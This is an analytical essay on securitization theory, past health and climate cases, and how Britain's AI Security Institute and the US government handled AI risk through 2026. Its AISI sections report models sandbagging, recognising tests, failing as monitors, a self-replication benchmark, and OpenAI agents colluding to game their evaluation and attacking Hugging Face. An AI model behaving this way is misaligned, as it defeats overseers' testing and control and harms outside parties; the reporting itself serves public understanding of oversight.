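Wæver wanted "less security, more politics". The idea came partly from Cold War Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the state, which gave them a pretext for repression. West German politicians who favoured détente tried to remove that pretext by making the regimes feel safer, so that disputes could return to ordinary bargaining.

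Wæver concluded from this that security is a tool for people already in power. A campaigner who convinces ministers that an issue threatens the nation's survival also gives them a claim to decide, with few constraints, what to do about it, and they may choose something the campaigner never wanted.

Wæver also gathered several warnings against treating the environment as a security matter. Security policy usually deals with an opponent who intends harm, whereas most pollution, like an AI accident, is a by-product of other activities. People who think in terms of "us" and "them" look for culprits abroad and overlook pollution at home. They also tend to defend the existing order, which may be part of the problem. Buzan leaned towards making producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs. This approach is similar to the growth bargain and shares its weaknesses.

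### When an emergency is justified

Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, thinks securitization is sometimes right, for instance against a highly lethal epidemic. *Symposium introduction* summarises the conditions under which Floyd considers it right, taken from an earlier book, *The Morality of Security*, which adapts the philosophical tradition on just wars.

The president facing the drought would have to meet five conditions before declaring an emergency. The drought must be real and likely enough to destroy the country or its essential character. The country must be worth defending, which means that it meets its people's basic needs and respects the basic needs of outsiders. The president must sincerely want to save the country, not seize the wells for private gain. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm. Finally, seizing the wells must be more likely to work than a milder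 measure such as rationing.

Floyd also limits what the government may do during the emergency. It must deal only with the drought, choose effective measures that do the least harm, and respect certain human rights. When the rain returns, the government should publicly declare the emergency over, give back the wells at once and act to prevent a relapse.

Meeting these conditions permits leaders to securitize an issue but does not oblige them to. In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that they have a duty to do so only as a last resort, which in practice means after ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat.

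The criminologist Ian Loader, replying in the same symposium, doubts that leaders would use such a list. They often deny that they are securitizing anything, so they can deny that the conditions apply to them, and few people turn to philosophy amid the excitement and anxiety of an emergency. His doubt seems right, but journalists, courts and voters can still use the list afterwards, and Floyd intended it partly for them.

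Floyd's rule for ending emergencies is harder to apply to AI because the danger from powerful AI systems, unlike a drought, presumably lasts as long as people can build them. A government that relied on emergency powers would have to give them up too early or keep them indefinitely. AI safety needs protections that last under normal politics, and emergencies are bad at producing such protections.

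### HIV/AIDS

By 1999, senior officials in President Bill Clinton's administration wanted to put AIDS on the security agenda, arguing that the epidemic was weakening armies, economies and governments. The UN Security Council discussed AIDS in January 2000, and in July it unanimously adopted a resolution on the epidemic sponsored by the United States. The resolution was the Council's first on any health issue, according to the United Nations (2000) account of the meeting.

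When the UN Security Council took up AIDS as a security matter, it adopted a modest text. *Resolution 1308* (2000) said that AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Four of its six operative paragraphs, which set out what the Council wanted done, were about peacekeepers and other personnel on peacekeeping missions. The Council asked for better training and encouraged voluntary, confidential testing. On treatment for everybody else, it expressed "keen interest" in further discussion.

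At its meeting on AIDS, the UN Security Council turned a disease that mostly affected civilians into a problem about soldiers. Treatment had been the main theme of an international AIDS conference in Durban that ended days earlier, and Peter Piot, head of the UN's AIDS programme, UNAIDS, came to the Council directly from there. Namibia's ambassador told the meeting that prevention was not enough, because governments without affordable drugs could do little for people who were already infected.

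The Council had a reasonable excuse, since peacekeeping is its job and several members, including Britain, said that other UN bodies should lead on AIDS. But this is one way the scope of a broad problem can shrink without anyone intending it. Campaigners take the problem to a security body, and its members pick out the part they know how to handle.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers of treating the disease as a security issue. Security language could raise awareness and money. But armies and intelligence services might take over from civil society, and they have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. States might help only where their national interest was at stake, and might reserve treatment for soldiers and elites. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could also undo years of work to reduce its stigma.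 Elbe thought securitization theory could not settle whether to use the strategy, but that people who knew the dangers could at least reduce them.

The Council avoided some of these dangers by insisting that testing be voluntary and confidential. It did not avoid the priority for soldiers.

Large sums of money did follow. In 2000, Clinton signed a law authorising $450 million for AIDS programmes abroad. In January 2003, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years for what became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). Total US spending on AIDS abroad rose from $2.3 billion in the 2004 budget year to $4.5 billion in 2007, according to *The Politics of PEPFAR* (Dietrich, 2007). With the $5.4 billion projected for 2008, the five-year total would reach $18 billion.

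The sequence of events doesn't support crediting the security argument for this rise in funding. American officials pressed the argument hardest in 1999 and 2000, when the sums were small. Bush then stopped using it. Dietrich reports that none of Bush's major speeches on AIDS contained the word "security", and that he spoke instead of compassion and a religious duty to help the suffering. Bush's choice of countries doesn't fit the security argument either. Security analysts worried that the next wave of the epidemic could destabilize China, India and Russia, but the 14 countries Bush chose for most of the new money were all in Africa and the Caribbean.

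Dietrich has better explanations for the timing. The price of AIDS drugs had fallen sharply, Uganda's prevention programme had shown encouraging results, and conservative Christians had joined liberal aid groups in asking for action. Jesse Helms, a senator who had long attacked foreign aid, came to support it. Campaigners were also presenting AIDS as a development and human rights issue in these years. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* compares both approaches with the security one.

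The security argument may have won over a few people inside the government, even though Bush presented the AIDS plan to the public as a work of mercy. Colin Powell, his first secretary of state, recalled telling the health secretary early on that AIDS was "a national security matter" and said that Bush accepted this immediately. But the New York Times' *In Global Battle on AIDS, Bush Creates Legacy* (2008) adds that little happened at first. *Keeping PEPFAR International AIDS Relief on Target* (Marshall, Schaefer and Moloney, 2008) describes the original case for the programme as humanitarian, with national security significance. The security argument probably accounted for only a small share of the $18 billion.

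The moral argument also had drawbacks, since any powerful sponsor, military or not, shapes the policy it supports. Congress required that at least a third of the prevention money go to promoting sexual abstinence, and it let religious groups refuse to hand out condoms. Officials were also slow to approve cheap generic drugs. By 2007 the programme counted 822,000 people on treatment in its target countries, well short of its goal of 2 million. Officials in Botswana disputed that count, saying that no one there was being treated directly with American money.

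Compassion, which people often call a soft argument for aid, held up fairly well. Dietrich expected later presidents to see aid based on compassion as optional, but several of them kept it going. The programme ran into serious trouble only after Donald Trump's administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, which interrupted many services.

The case for treating AIDS as a security threat also weakened over time. Advocates had warned that the disease would severely weaken African armies and cause states to collapse, but later researchers found much weaker evidence for this than the early warnings implied. McInnes and Rushton argue that factual claims are a crucial part of any attempt to make an issue a security matter, so doubts about the facts can undo it. Advocates of AI safety who tell ministers that a particular disaster will happen by a particular date are taking the same risk.

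### Ebola

In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider the argument that governments should reserve the security label for rapidly spreading diseases, because emergency measures can suspend ordinary rights. They note that this would exclude HIV, which takes years to kill. Ebola, which spreads through contact with bodily fluids and killed many of its victims within a couple of weeks during the 2014 West African epidemic, would still qualify.

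The World Health Organization (WHO) reported the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control, but WHO declared an international emergency only in August. On 16 September, President Barack Obama, who had called Ebola a national security priority, announced that he would send up to 3,000 American troops to help in Liberia. Two days later, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, calling the scale of the outbreak "a threat to international peace and security". About 130 countries sponsored the resolution, a record, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission the next day.

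After months of delay, the international response to Ebola seemed to come together within a week, partly because leaders framed the disease as a security issue. Once a president calls a disease a security priority, the army can treat it as part of its job, and a UN Security Council resolution makes it easier for other governments to send help. But Obama had announced the largest deployment before the Council voted, so the resolution cannot have caused that deployment.

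The danger had also grown. Cases in Liberia were doubling every few weeks, and that same month the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by late January if nothing improved. A government that saw this forecast had strong reason to act, whether or not it called the disease a security threat. MSF, which normally avoids working with armies, had asked for military help because few other organisations could move people and equipment as fast.

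The framing probably influenced what governments did more than whether they acted. American soldiers were good at building, so they built treatment units. The first opened in November, when new cases in Liberia were already falling, partly because people had changed how they nursed the sick and buried the dead. Norimitsu Onishi of the New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 units the Americans built had treated 28 Ebola patients, and that nine of the units had treated none. Nobody could have known in September that the epidemic would start to decline so soon, and having too many beds is better than having too few. But teams that traced contacts and worked with local communities could have adapted more easily as the outbreak moved.

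Liberia's government had already shown how emergency powers can do harm. In August, soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital, Monrovia, with tens of thousands of people inside. Residents protested, security forces opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy died. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. By Floyd's conditions, the threat was real enough to justify an emergency, but the quarantine fails because it did serious harm, violated basic rights and gave frightened people a reason to hide their sick relatives.

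Security thinking also led other countries to tighten their borders. In Resolution 2177, the UN Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and called on governments to lift general travel restrictions, because these isolated the affected countries and delayed help. Within six weeks, Australia and Canada had nonetheless stopped issuing visas to most people from those countries.

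### Climate change

Governments have often presented climate change as a security threat, but they have taken very few extraordinary measures in response. Britain brought the subject to the UN Security Council in April 2007, and more than 50 countries spoke. China's representative said the Council lacked the expertise and broad membership to deal with climate change, and many developing countries agreed. They preferred the UN's climate negotiations, in which all of them had a seat and no country had a veto.

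In 2011, the UN Security Council agreed only on a statement that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the 15 members voted for it, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

As with AIDS, treating climate change as a security matter left out most of the problem. The failed resolution addressed the conflicts that a warmer climate might worsen, a natural concern for a body that deals with conflict, but it would not have required any country to burn less coal. Armed forces that took up climate change tended to plan for flooded bases and more disaster relief.

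One explanation for the lack of emergency measures is that climate change doesn't fit the theory. It has no enemy, and it is partly caused by the audience's own driving and heating. The damage also builds up over decades, so governments rarely face a moment when they must act or lose everything. Leaders surely also did not want to pay for emissions cuts, but a plausible enemy tends to make people more willing to pay.

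Olaf Corry offered a different reading in *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012). Corry argued that much climate policy uses the language of risk, and that this is a separate kind of politics rather than a weaker version of the language of threats. Riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to lasting precautions instead of emergency action against an enemy. For example, a city worried about arson might hunt for the arsonist, but it might also take the riskification approach and require fire doors in every building, which limit the damage however a fire starts.

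Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) use a three-part version of this distinction in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials who see an issue as a threat justify secrecy and exceptional powers in the name of survival. Those who see it as a risk justify precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials weigh the issue against other goods, such as cheap energy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the risk approach for AI because they expect it to last longer and to make cooperation easier. Their evidence is a study of 25 texts and statements, which can show how people talk about AI but not which approach would work.

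In 2008, a year after raising climate change at the UN Security Council, Britain passed the Climate Change Act through ordinary legislation. The Act set a legal target for cutting emissions by 2050 and required governments to set limits for each five-year period until then. It also created an independent committee to advise on the limits and report publicly on progress. Governments of both main parties have kept the Act, and the High Court has twice ruled that ministers' plans for meeting the targets were unlawful.

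This is the fire-door approach, and it does well on strictness, independence, openness and durability. Its targets leave out emissions from making imported goods, so its scope is narrower than it looks. Britain has a relatively good record on emissions, but the Act may not have caused it, since the country had other reasons to burn less coal. Still, Parliament created a working institution without declaring an emergency, which is more than the one long debate and mild statement that Britain's diplomats got from the security argument.

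### How the cases score

The table uses the six tests to compare what governments did under the security label with what they had done before. It leaves out PEPFAR and the Climate Change Act because the security argument played at most a minor part in either.

| Test | HIV/AIDS | Ebola | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Worse: mostly peacekeepers | Worse: one outbreak, with less attention to the weak health systems behind it | Worse: conflicts that warming may aggravate, but not emissions |
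| Strictness | No change: testing stayed voluntary | Mixed: harsh quarantine in Liberia, but only advice from the Council | No change |
| Authority | No change: the Council could only encourage | Better for soldiers inside Liberia, no change for the Council | No change |
| Independence | No change: states ran their own programmes | No clear change | No change |
| Openness | Slightly better: UNAIDS shared more information on each country | No clear change | Slightly better: more public debate |
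| Durability | Better: the Council returned to AIDS in 2011 | Worse: the UN mission closed within a year | No change: Russia blocked a permanent role |

The UN Security Council adopted a second resolution on AIDS, number 1983, more than a decade after the first (United Nations, 2011). This shows that the issue stayed on the Council's agenda, but not that the policy had much effect.

The scope narrowed in every case, but the harm was limited because the security work was added to existing work and other bodies went on covering the rest. UNAIDS still worked on treatment for civilians while the UN Security Council discussed peacekeepers, and the climate negotiations continued separately. If a government instead turns its only AI safety body into a security body, nobody may be left to deal with problems outside its new remit.

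### Testing the words alone

These cases will always leave some doubt about the effect of the security framing, because nobody can observe how the same epidemic would have gone if it had been framed differently. An experiment can isolate that effect by giving similar people different descriptions of the same problem.

Teresa Myers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 Americans in December 2010 for *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012). The participants came from six groups, ranging from people alarmed about climate change to people who dismissed it. Each read a randomly chosen news article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. All three articles also described the benefits of acting.

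Across the groups, the health article was the most likely to produce feelings that go with support for action, such as hope. The security article seemed to anger some of the doubtful and dismissive readers. Advocates had hoped to win these readers over by talking about national security, on the theory that conservatives respect the army.

The researchers were right to state the finding about anger cautiously, because six groups and three articles make 18 combinations, with an average of only about 63 people in each. The study also measured feelings straight after reading, and a person can feel hopeful about a policy without wanting to pay for it. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in a 2016 study that presenting climate policy as good for health, the economy or community life did little to increase support for it, although they did not test a security argument.

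Ministers and generals may also react differently from the public. A general who reads that climate change threatens national security learns that dealing with it is part of the job, while a sceptical voter may suspect a trick. Advocates could therefore gain by making the security argument privately to a government department but lose by making it in public. Powell and Bush may have ended up doing something similar on AIDS, discussing security in the phone call and appealing to mercy in the speech.

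## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became a security institute?

In February 2025, Britain's only AI safety body, the AI Safety Institute, changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI). It dropped its work on bias but expanded its research on loss of control. In November 2026, its directors warned the prime minister that AI companies might lose control of what they were building. AISI tests frontier models but still has no legal right to see them.

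### The institute before the change

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute in November 2023, at the time of the world's first AI safety summit. Its job, according to its founding document, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. The tests would cover misuse (such as help with weapons or hacking), effects on society, the security of the AI systems themselves, and loss of control. The government said the institute was not a regulator.

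The institute classed bias under AI's effects on society. In early 2024 its researchers reported that an image generator mostly produced non-white faces when they asked it for "a person stealing". Bias and similar topics seem always to have been a small part of the institute's work, since most of its early publications dealt with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

The institute inherited a £100 million commitment from the taskforce it replaced. By May 2024 it had just over 30 technical staff, and by 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year.

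### What ministers removed and added

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Kyle's department stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Excluding bias narrowed the institute's work, but it had no research programme on freedom of speech to drop. The mention of free speech probably had more to do with the new US administration, which was accusing European governments of censorship.

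Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how AI helps people commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists. Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start.

The official reasons for having an institute did change. In 2023, its mission was to keep advances in AI from taking humanity by surprise. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, published in May 2025, opens with AI's place in the government's plan for economic growth, then says the country must address AI's security risks "to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". The agenda evidently appeals to growth, security and public acceptance because those arguments persuade governments.

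### Research on loss of control

The institute's 2025 agenda still covered loss of control, although the announcement alone might have suggested that this risk would fade from its work because it needs no attacker. The agenda listed autonomous systems as a risk to study, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime and two areas on society. It also set out separate programmes on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and on control, which means stopping a system from doing serious damage even if alignment has failed.

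In April 2025, two months after the renaming, researchers at the AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers without permission. To do this, an agent would need to obtain computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keep the copies running, so the researchers tested steps like these separately. The institute included this work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public assessment of two years of testing. According to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models increasingly had some of the abilities needed to spread across the internet but were unlikely to manage it in real conditions.

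The trends report also went beyond conventional security work by covering sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so looks less capable than it is. Some models could do this when researchers told them to. The researchers had not caught any model doing it without being told to, but they warned that their detection methods might work less well on more capable models.

The institute's grants show the same pattern. Under its old name, it had promised £8.5 million for research on making society more resilient to AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Some of that money came from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so not all of the increase was government spending.

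The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, and its website lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among its main lines of research. Alignment and loss-of-control work clearly grew in absolute terms. Security work was expanding too, so without a breakdown of spending by team it is hard to tell whether alignment and loss-of-control work also grew as a share of the total. The change of name may have had little to do with the growth. AI systems became far more capable over the same period, and a government might have paid for more research on them whatever the institute was called.

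### How the critics' predictions turned out

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected in February 2025 that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, with no sign of who else would deal with them. He was right about bias, which does not appear among the risk areas in the security institute's 2025 agenda. British equality law still applies to an employer who uses a biased hiring tool, but a court hears such a case only after somebody has missed out on a job.

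The prediction was too gloomy about other social harms. The institute kept a team working on human influence, which published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Neither project has much to do with national security in the ordinary sense.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade for ethics that would weaken Britain's ability to lead the global debate on AI. However, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the institute was becoming a blueprint for other governments, and that even the Trump administration was considering rules somewhat similar to its approach. Dudfield could fairly answer that those governments were copying the institute's testing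 of dangerous capabilities, not the ethics.

Britain was still working to prevent catastrophic accidents after it dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, as the institute's directors showed publicly. Others had taken the change to mean that Britain was giving up this work.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent a four-page letter about using AI to build better AI to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they judged that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times quoted the line in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace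 human control* (2026).

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), sets out the figures in the letter. OpenAI says each of its researchers now directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates from the companies' internal data that this has made models improve about twice as fast.

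Agent hours measure effort, not progress. At OpenAI they rose about 12-fold within the year, but METR estimates that the overall speed-up is only about 2-fold, so much of the extra work presumably achieved little. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Even so, doubling the speed halves the time everyone has to test each new model and fix what they find.

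The letter's other main point was that safety techniques are not keeping up. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They had specific problems in mind:

- **Models can tell when they are being tested.** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised this in 85% of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A driver who has spotted the speed camera tells the police little about how fast people drive elsewhere.
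- **Models make unreliable guards.** When testers had Astra monitor another model, it missed 19% of known violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%, apparently because a plausible explanation made bad behaviour look acceptable.
- **People see very little.** About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Of some 100,000 records of agent activity that an automated system flagged, people looked at about 50.

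The letter also described a real failure. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Their caution avoids the overconfidence of the early warnings about AIDS, but a government that waits for proof may get it too late to use it.

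A body that had really narrowed its remit to hostile attackers would have had no reason to write this letter.

### What the government did with it

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day and quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Burnham told them that "Humans must always retain control over AI systems." According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it. The committee is meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so the same ministers will weigh growth against safety. Burnham also promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries, asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

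Companies could turn down the offer. The firmer domestic measures were about cyberattacks. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had just suffered an attack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. He ordered an investigation, a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for services such as health, energy and water. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should follow those rules.

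The institute's own measurements help explain the urgency. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. At the earlier rate, the tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with more than 5 times as long if the length doubles every five months. The strongest models released since then are improving faster still.

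Still, the government responded most concretely to people using AI to attack Britain, whereas the directors had warned that developers might lose control of their own systems.

British policy still gives some attention to loss of control. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to explore covering it through the cyber bill and the wider rules around the bill, along with ways to report serious incidents and near misses. But the stated aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI systems that evade oversight, not to make developers prove that they can control their systems. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan did address developers directly, but only with advice: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

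In Dryzek's terms, the institute has reached the centre of government but has not yet shaped core policy on the danger it described. Nobody has had to delay a model because of the letter, but the letter is less than a week old, and a Cabinet committee can hardly have done much in that time.

### The money

The Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million from the autumn Budget as part of its effort to keep people safe. The money covers testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers had settled the funding weeks before the letter, so it was not a response to it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), from 24 October, gives a more useful breakdown of the main security items.

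| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute: testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| Cyber defence: a National Cyber Shield (£60 million) and a centre that finds weaknesses in critical systems (£70 million) | £130 million |
| Biosecurity: an AI laboratory (£100 million), plus surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) | £165 million |

The institute gets £120 million, or 29% of the £415 million in the table. Its share of the £500 million headline figure is unclear, because the Prime Minister's Office described that sum differently and did not mention biosecurity. If the £120 million is all the money for testing, it is less than a quarter of the headline figure. The Treasury also did not say how many years the £120 million covers, so it cannot be added to the old budget of £66 million a year.

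Even with these uncertainties, £120 million is a lot for a research body of this size. The security argument has helped the institute's finances, though it has helped cyber defence and biosecurity even more. Together, those two fields received more than twice as much as the institute.

### Seventeen days

The institute's funding is of no use without models to test, and developers have never been required to give it access to unreleased ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed this out before the renaming, and the weakness became obvious in September 2026.

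Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to an official cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and felt entitled to test them first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and made it available only to a set of American organisations.

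On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

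The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports, and the real gap in access was probably longer. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks"* reports that Burnham had faced questions in the House of Commons about an earlier refusal. The institute could continue some of its work because its researchers had older models and openly released ones to study.

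The interruption counts against the idea that a security label would strengthen the institute. Britain had adopted the language of national security, and the White House used it to keep British testers out. If a new model can find weaknesses in software, the government that sees it first can repair its own systems first, so it has a reason to make even a close ally wait. If it saw testing mainly as a way to catch dangerous faults, it would want as many competent testers as possible.

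A law could give the institute a right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Neither change had happened two years later. After the attack on Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

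### Six tests for the institute

| Test | Before February 2025 | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse, social effects including bias, system security, loss of control | No bias work; more on crime and loss of control | Mixed |
| Strictness | No binding safety limits | No binding safety limits | No change |
| Authority | Companies chose whether to give access | Companies still choose, and Washington can lean on them | No change in law, weaker in practice |
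| Independence | Government scientists who relied on companies for access | The same, with company money in the alignment grants | Slightly worse |
| Openness | Some test results public, often without model names | A public trends report, shared tools and a published letter | Better |
| Durability | A programme inside a ministry | The same, with more money and support from both main parties | Slightly better |

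Britain pays the institute's scientists, and there is no evidence that company money has softened their findings. The November letter was unflattering to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a laboratory that dislikes an assessment can be slow to hand over its next model, and the institute cannot make it hurry. Sunak said in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but they can still decide whether to submit their models for testing.

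Openness also depends on goodwill. The letter is public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and another prime minister might have kept it private. The institute's durability depends on goodwill too. It has lasted under three prime ministers, but Kyle was able to change its name and drop a research area by announcement, without a vote in Parliament. A less friendly minister could drop alignment research in the same way.

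Legal access would not solve everything, even for a friendly government. Companies now use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. If a British law applied only when a model went on sale, the institute would get access after the model had already helped build its successor, the stage the directors' letter was about.

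## What has national security concern led the United States government to do about AI?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models for 19 days, and OpenAI held back one of its own models at the government's request. No American law requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. The Trump administration acted mostly out of fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it has gone further than Britain in controlling what companies release. It has done much less about the risk of people losing control of AI, even after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked another company.

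### The renaming of June 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share information with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Washington news site NOTUS.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop, which covers government technology, wrote that the center's main role looked much the same as before. It would still test models for weaknesses and be the industry's first contact in government.

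After its change of name, the center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept its focus on security more than on other kinds of safety. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is awkward because it tests those companies' products.

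(The long new name comes from an order of 29 September 2026. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, Trump told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI is still the clearer name.)

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an advanced ability to find weaknesses in software. The model alarmed the intelligence agencies and the cybersecurity industry, and NOTUS dates the administration's change of tone to its release. Small banks took concerns about their own defences to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became one of the officials pushing for action.

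On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The department then deleted the announcement from its website without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* predicted that people would read the deletion as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but without the power to block them.

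The disagreement nearly stopped the executive order. On 21 May, Trump abruptly called off the signing because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a version that gave the government 30 days with a new model. Earlier drafts had given it 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

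Officials who wanted a long review feared attacks on American computers, and those who wanted a short one feared that China would catch up, so both could claim to be protecting the nation. Agreeing that AI is a security matter therefore did not settle the main question of how much delay security justifies.

Most of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is about cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect their own networks, hire specialists, prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find and fix software flaws. One section creates the review of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse.

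Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but he told the Associated Press that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### Nineteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.

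A ban on foreigners using the models also cut off Americans. Under US export law, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic presumably could not check every user's nationality, so it had to block everyone. The models came back on 1 July. By then, as the AI policy consultant De Mooy observed, every hospital, bank and university that relied on them had learned that the government could cut off a critical supplier without warning.

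The legal basis looks thin. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a foreign user has only "potential access" to a chatbot's future answers, because they do not exist yet. The Commerce Department's own export bureau has said that such access does not count as releasing technology. The department might have done better to put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. But a Biden-era rule would have created the category for AI model weights, and Trump's officials had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

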